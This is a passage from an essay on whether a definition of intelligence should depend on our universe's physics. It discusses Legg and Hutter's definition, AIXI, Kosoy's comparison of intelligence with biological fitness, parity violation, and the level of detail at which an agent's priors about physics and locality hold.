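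Someone who defines intelligence by our physics can reply that a mind in a simulated game still runs on a computer in our universe. That brings the mind within the definition, but the mind observes only the game, where energy may not be conserved even though the computer's chips conserve it. A useful prior for that mind would favour the sorts of rules that programmers write. This is close to a preference for short programs, although programmers also copy much of their own world into games.

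Universes with different laws are a clearer test case, because they don't have to run on our computers. Legg and Hutter's definition would apply there without change. A definition that admits only worlds with our laws would give no score to any mind there, however well it planned. That seems wrong if intelligence is an ability, as speed is. This exclusion matters for understanding what intelligence is, but much less for building it, because nobody will ever meet those minds and leaving them out doesn't make it harder to predict how an AI system will behave here.

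The same question arises in mathematics. There are infinitely many primes whatever the mass of an electron is, and knowing that the weak force treats left and right differently doesn't help anyone prove that there are infinitely many primes. Yet finding the proof is a good example of intelligence. A physical definition can count a correct proof as a success, but the physics in the prior does little to explain how anyone found it.

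A formal proof has some of the structure that helps with physics. Each line follows from a few earlier lines by rules that stay the same throughout, much as each cell in the ring of 100 followed from its neighbours by the same rule everywhere. But those earlier lines may be far away, so the helpful features are the small number of inputs and the constant rules, neither of which is specific to our universe.

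The universal prior doesn't explain mathematical discovery well either. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it would never be in doubt about the millionth digit of pi. Mathematicians struggle because they can't yet see what follows from what they already know. A theory of this kind of reasoning has to describe agents with limited computing power, whatever range of worlds it covers.

### Intelligence compared with fitness

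One reply to all these cases is that a definition can be relative to a world without being defective. Biologists measure fitness, roughly, by how many descendants an organism can expect to have, which depends on where it lives. A polar bear is fit in the Arctic but would be unfit in the Sahara, and this doesn't mean biologists need to average fitness over all possible climates. Similarly, we could define a mind's intelligence relative to our universe and leave open how it would do under other laws.

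The essay that Kosoy answered suggested that intelligence might be as messy as biological fitness. It argued that no biologist could write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because fitness depends on the whole body and its surroundings. Kosoy replied that fitness has a fairly precise definition once people agree on what counts as a descendant. The complexity of organisms doesn't prevent a general theory of how evolution works in different environments.

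Biology has a measure that depends on the environment, fitness, and a theory that doesn't, natural selection. Natural selection works wherever things make copies of themselves, the copies vary, and some variants leave more copies than others. This could happen in a simulation or under different physical laws. If intelligence is similar, a score may refer to our world, as the defenders of physics want, while the theory behind it remains general, as Kosoy wants.

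The comparison between intelligence and fitness fails in an important way. People expect an intelligent person to do well in unfamiliar surroundings, but they don't expect a polar bear that is fit in the Arctic to be fit in the Sahara. Human intelligence was useful in prehistoric Africa and also on the moon. A score for a single setting would not capture this generality, which is what makes intelligence worth measuring separately from fitness. A definition relative to our universe can avoid this problem by covering many settings within it, but then someone has to choose the settings and how to weight them.

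The essay also questioned whether a general theory would be of much use, since models of evolution don't help anyone build a better bird. Kosoy thought building a mind was more like building a car. Engineers who relied on trial and error without mechanics or chemistry might produce cars that exploded too rarely for tests to reveal the danger. Her example supports having a theory, but mechanics and chemistry are theories about our world, and a car designer doesn't need to know how engines would work under other physical laws.

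### Which level of physics?

"Our physics" can mean the equations for particles or the behaviour of cups and doors, and an assumption can be true of one and false of the other.

The weak force violates mirror symmetry, but Lee and Yang calculated that such a violation would be far too small to show up in ordinary measurements of atoms and nuclei. A household robot could therefore assume that the particles in its kitchen obey mirror-symmetric laws and never notice the error. It would soon get into trouble if it assumed the same symmetry in everyday objects and conventions. Most screws tighten clockwise, English runs from left to right, and cars keep to one side of the road. The laws of physics would allow the opposite conventions, so the robot has to know which ones people use.

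An agent that meets only everyday objects gains little from particle physics. Even if its equations are correct, it still has to learn where they are useful. One participant in the 2009 discussions on LessWrong asked how an agent given Newton's laws would know that they don't help predict a crowd. People obey these laws, but to predict a crowd from them the agent would need the position of every atom and far more computing power than it has. Goertzel's everyday world is a better guide to what such an agent should assume, although it includes history and culture as well as physics.

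A prior written for everyday life has the opposite weakness. It would have served Wu badly, because everyday objects don't show the parity violation she found in cold cobalt-60. An agent that may one day do physics must be able to learn that its familiar rules stop applying at other scales, which is another reason to treat those rules as preferences rather than strict requirements.

Whether locality holds also depends on the model's level of detail. A text message from Tokyo can make someone in Paris stand up and leave the room. The assumption holds if the agent's model includes the radio waves and cables that carry the message, since each step affects only what is near it. It fails if the model includes only people and rooms, because an event in Tokyo then affects Paris without affecting anything in between. A bounded agent will often have to use the less detailed model because it can't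 keep track of every cable.
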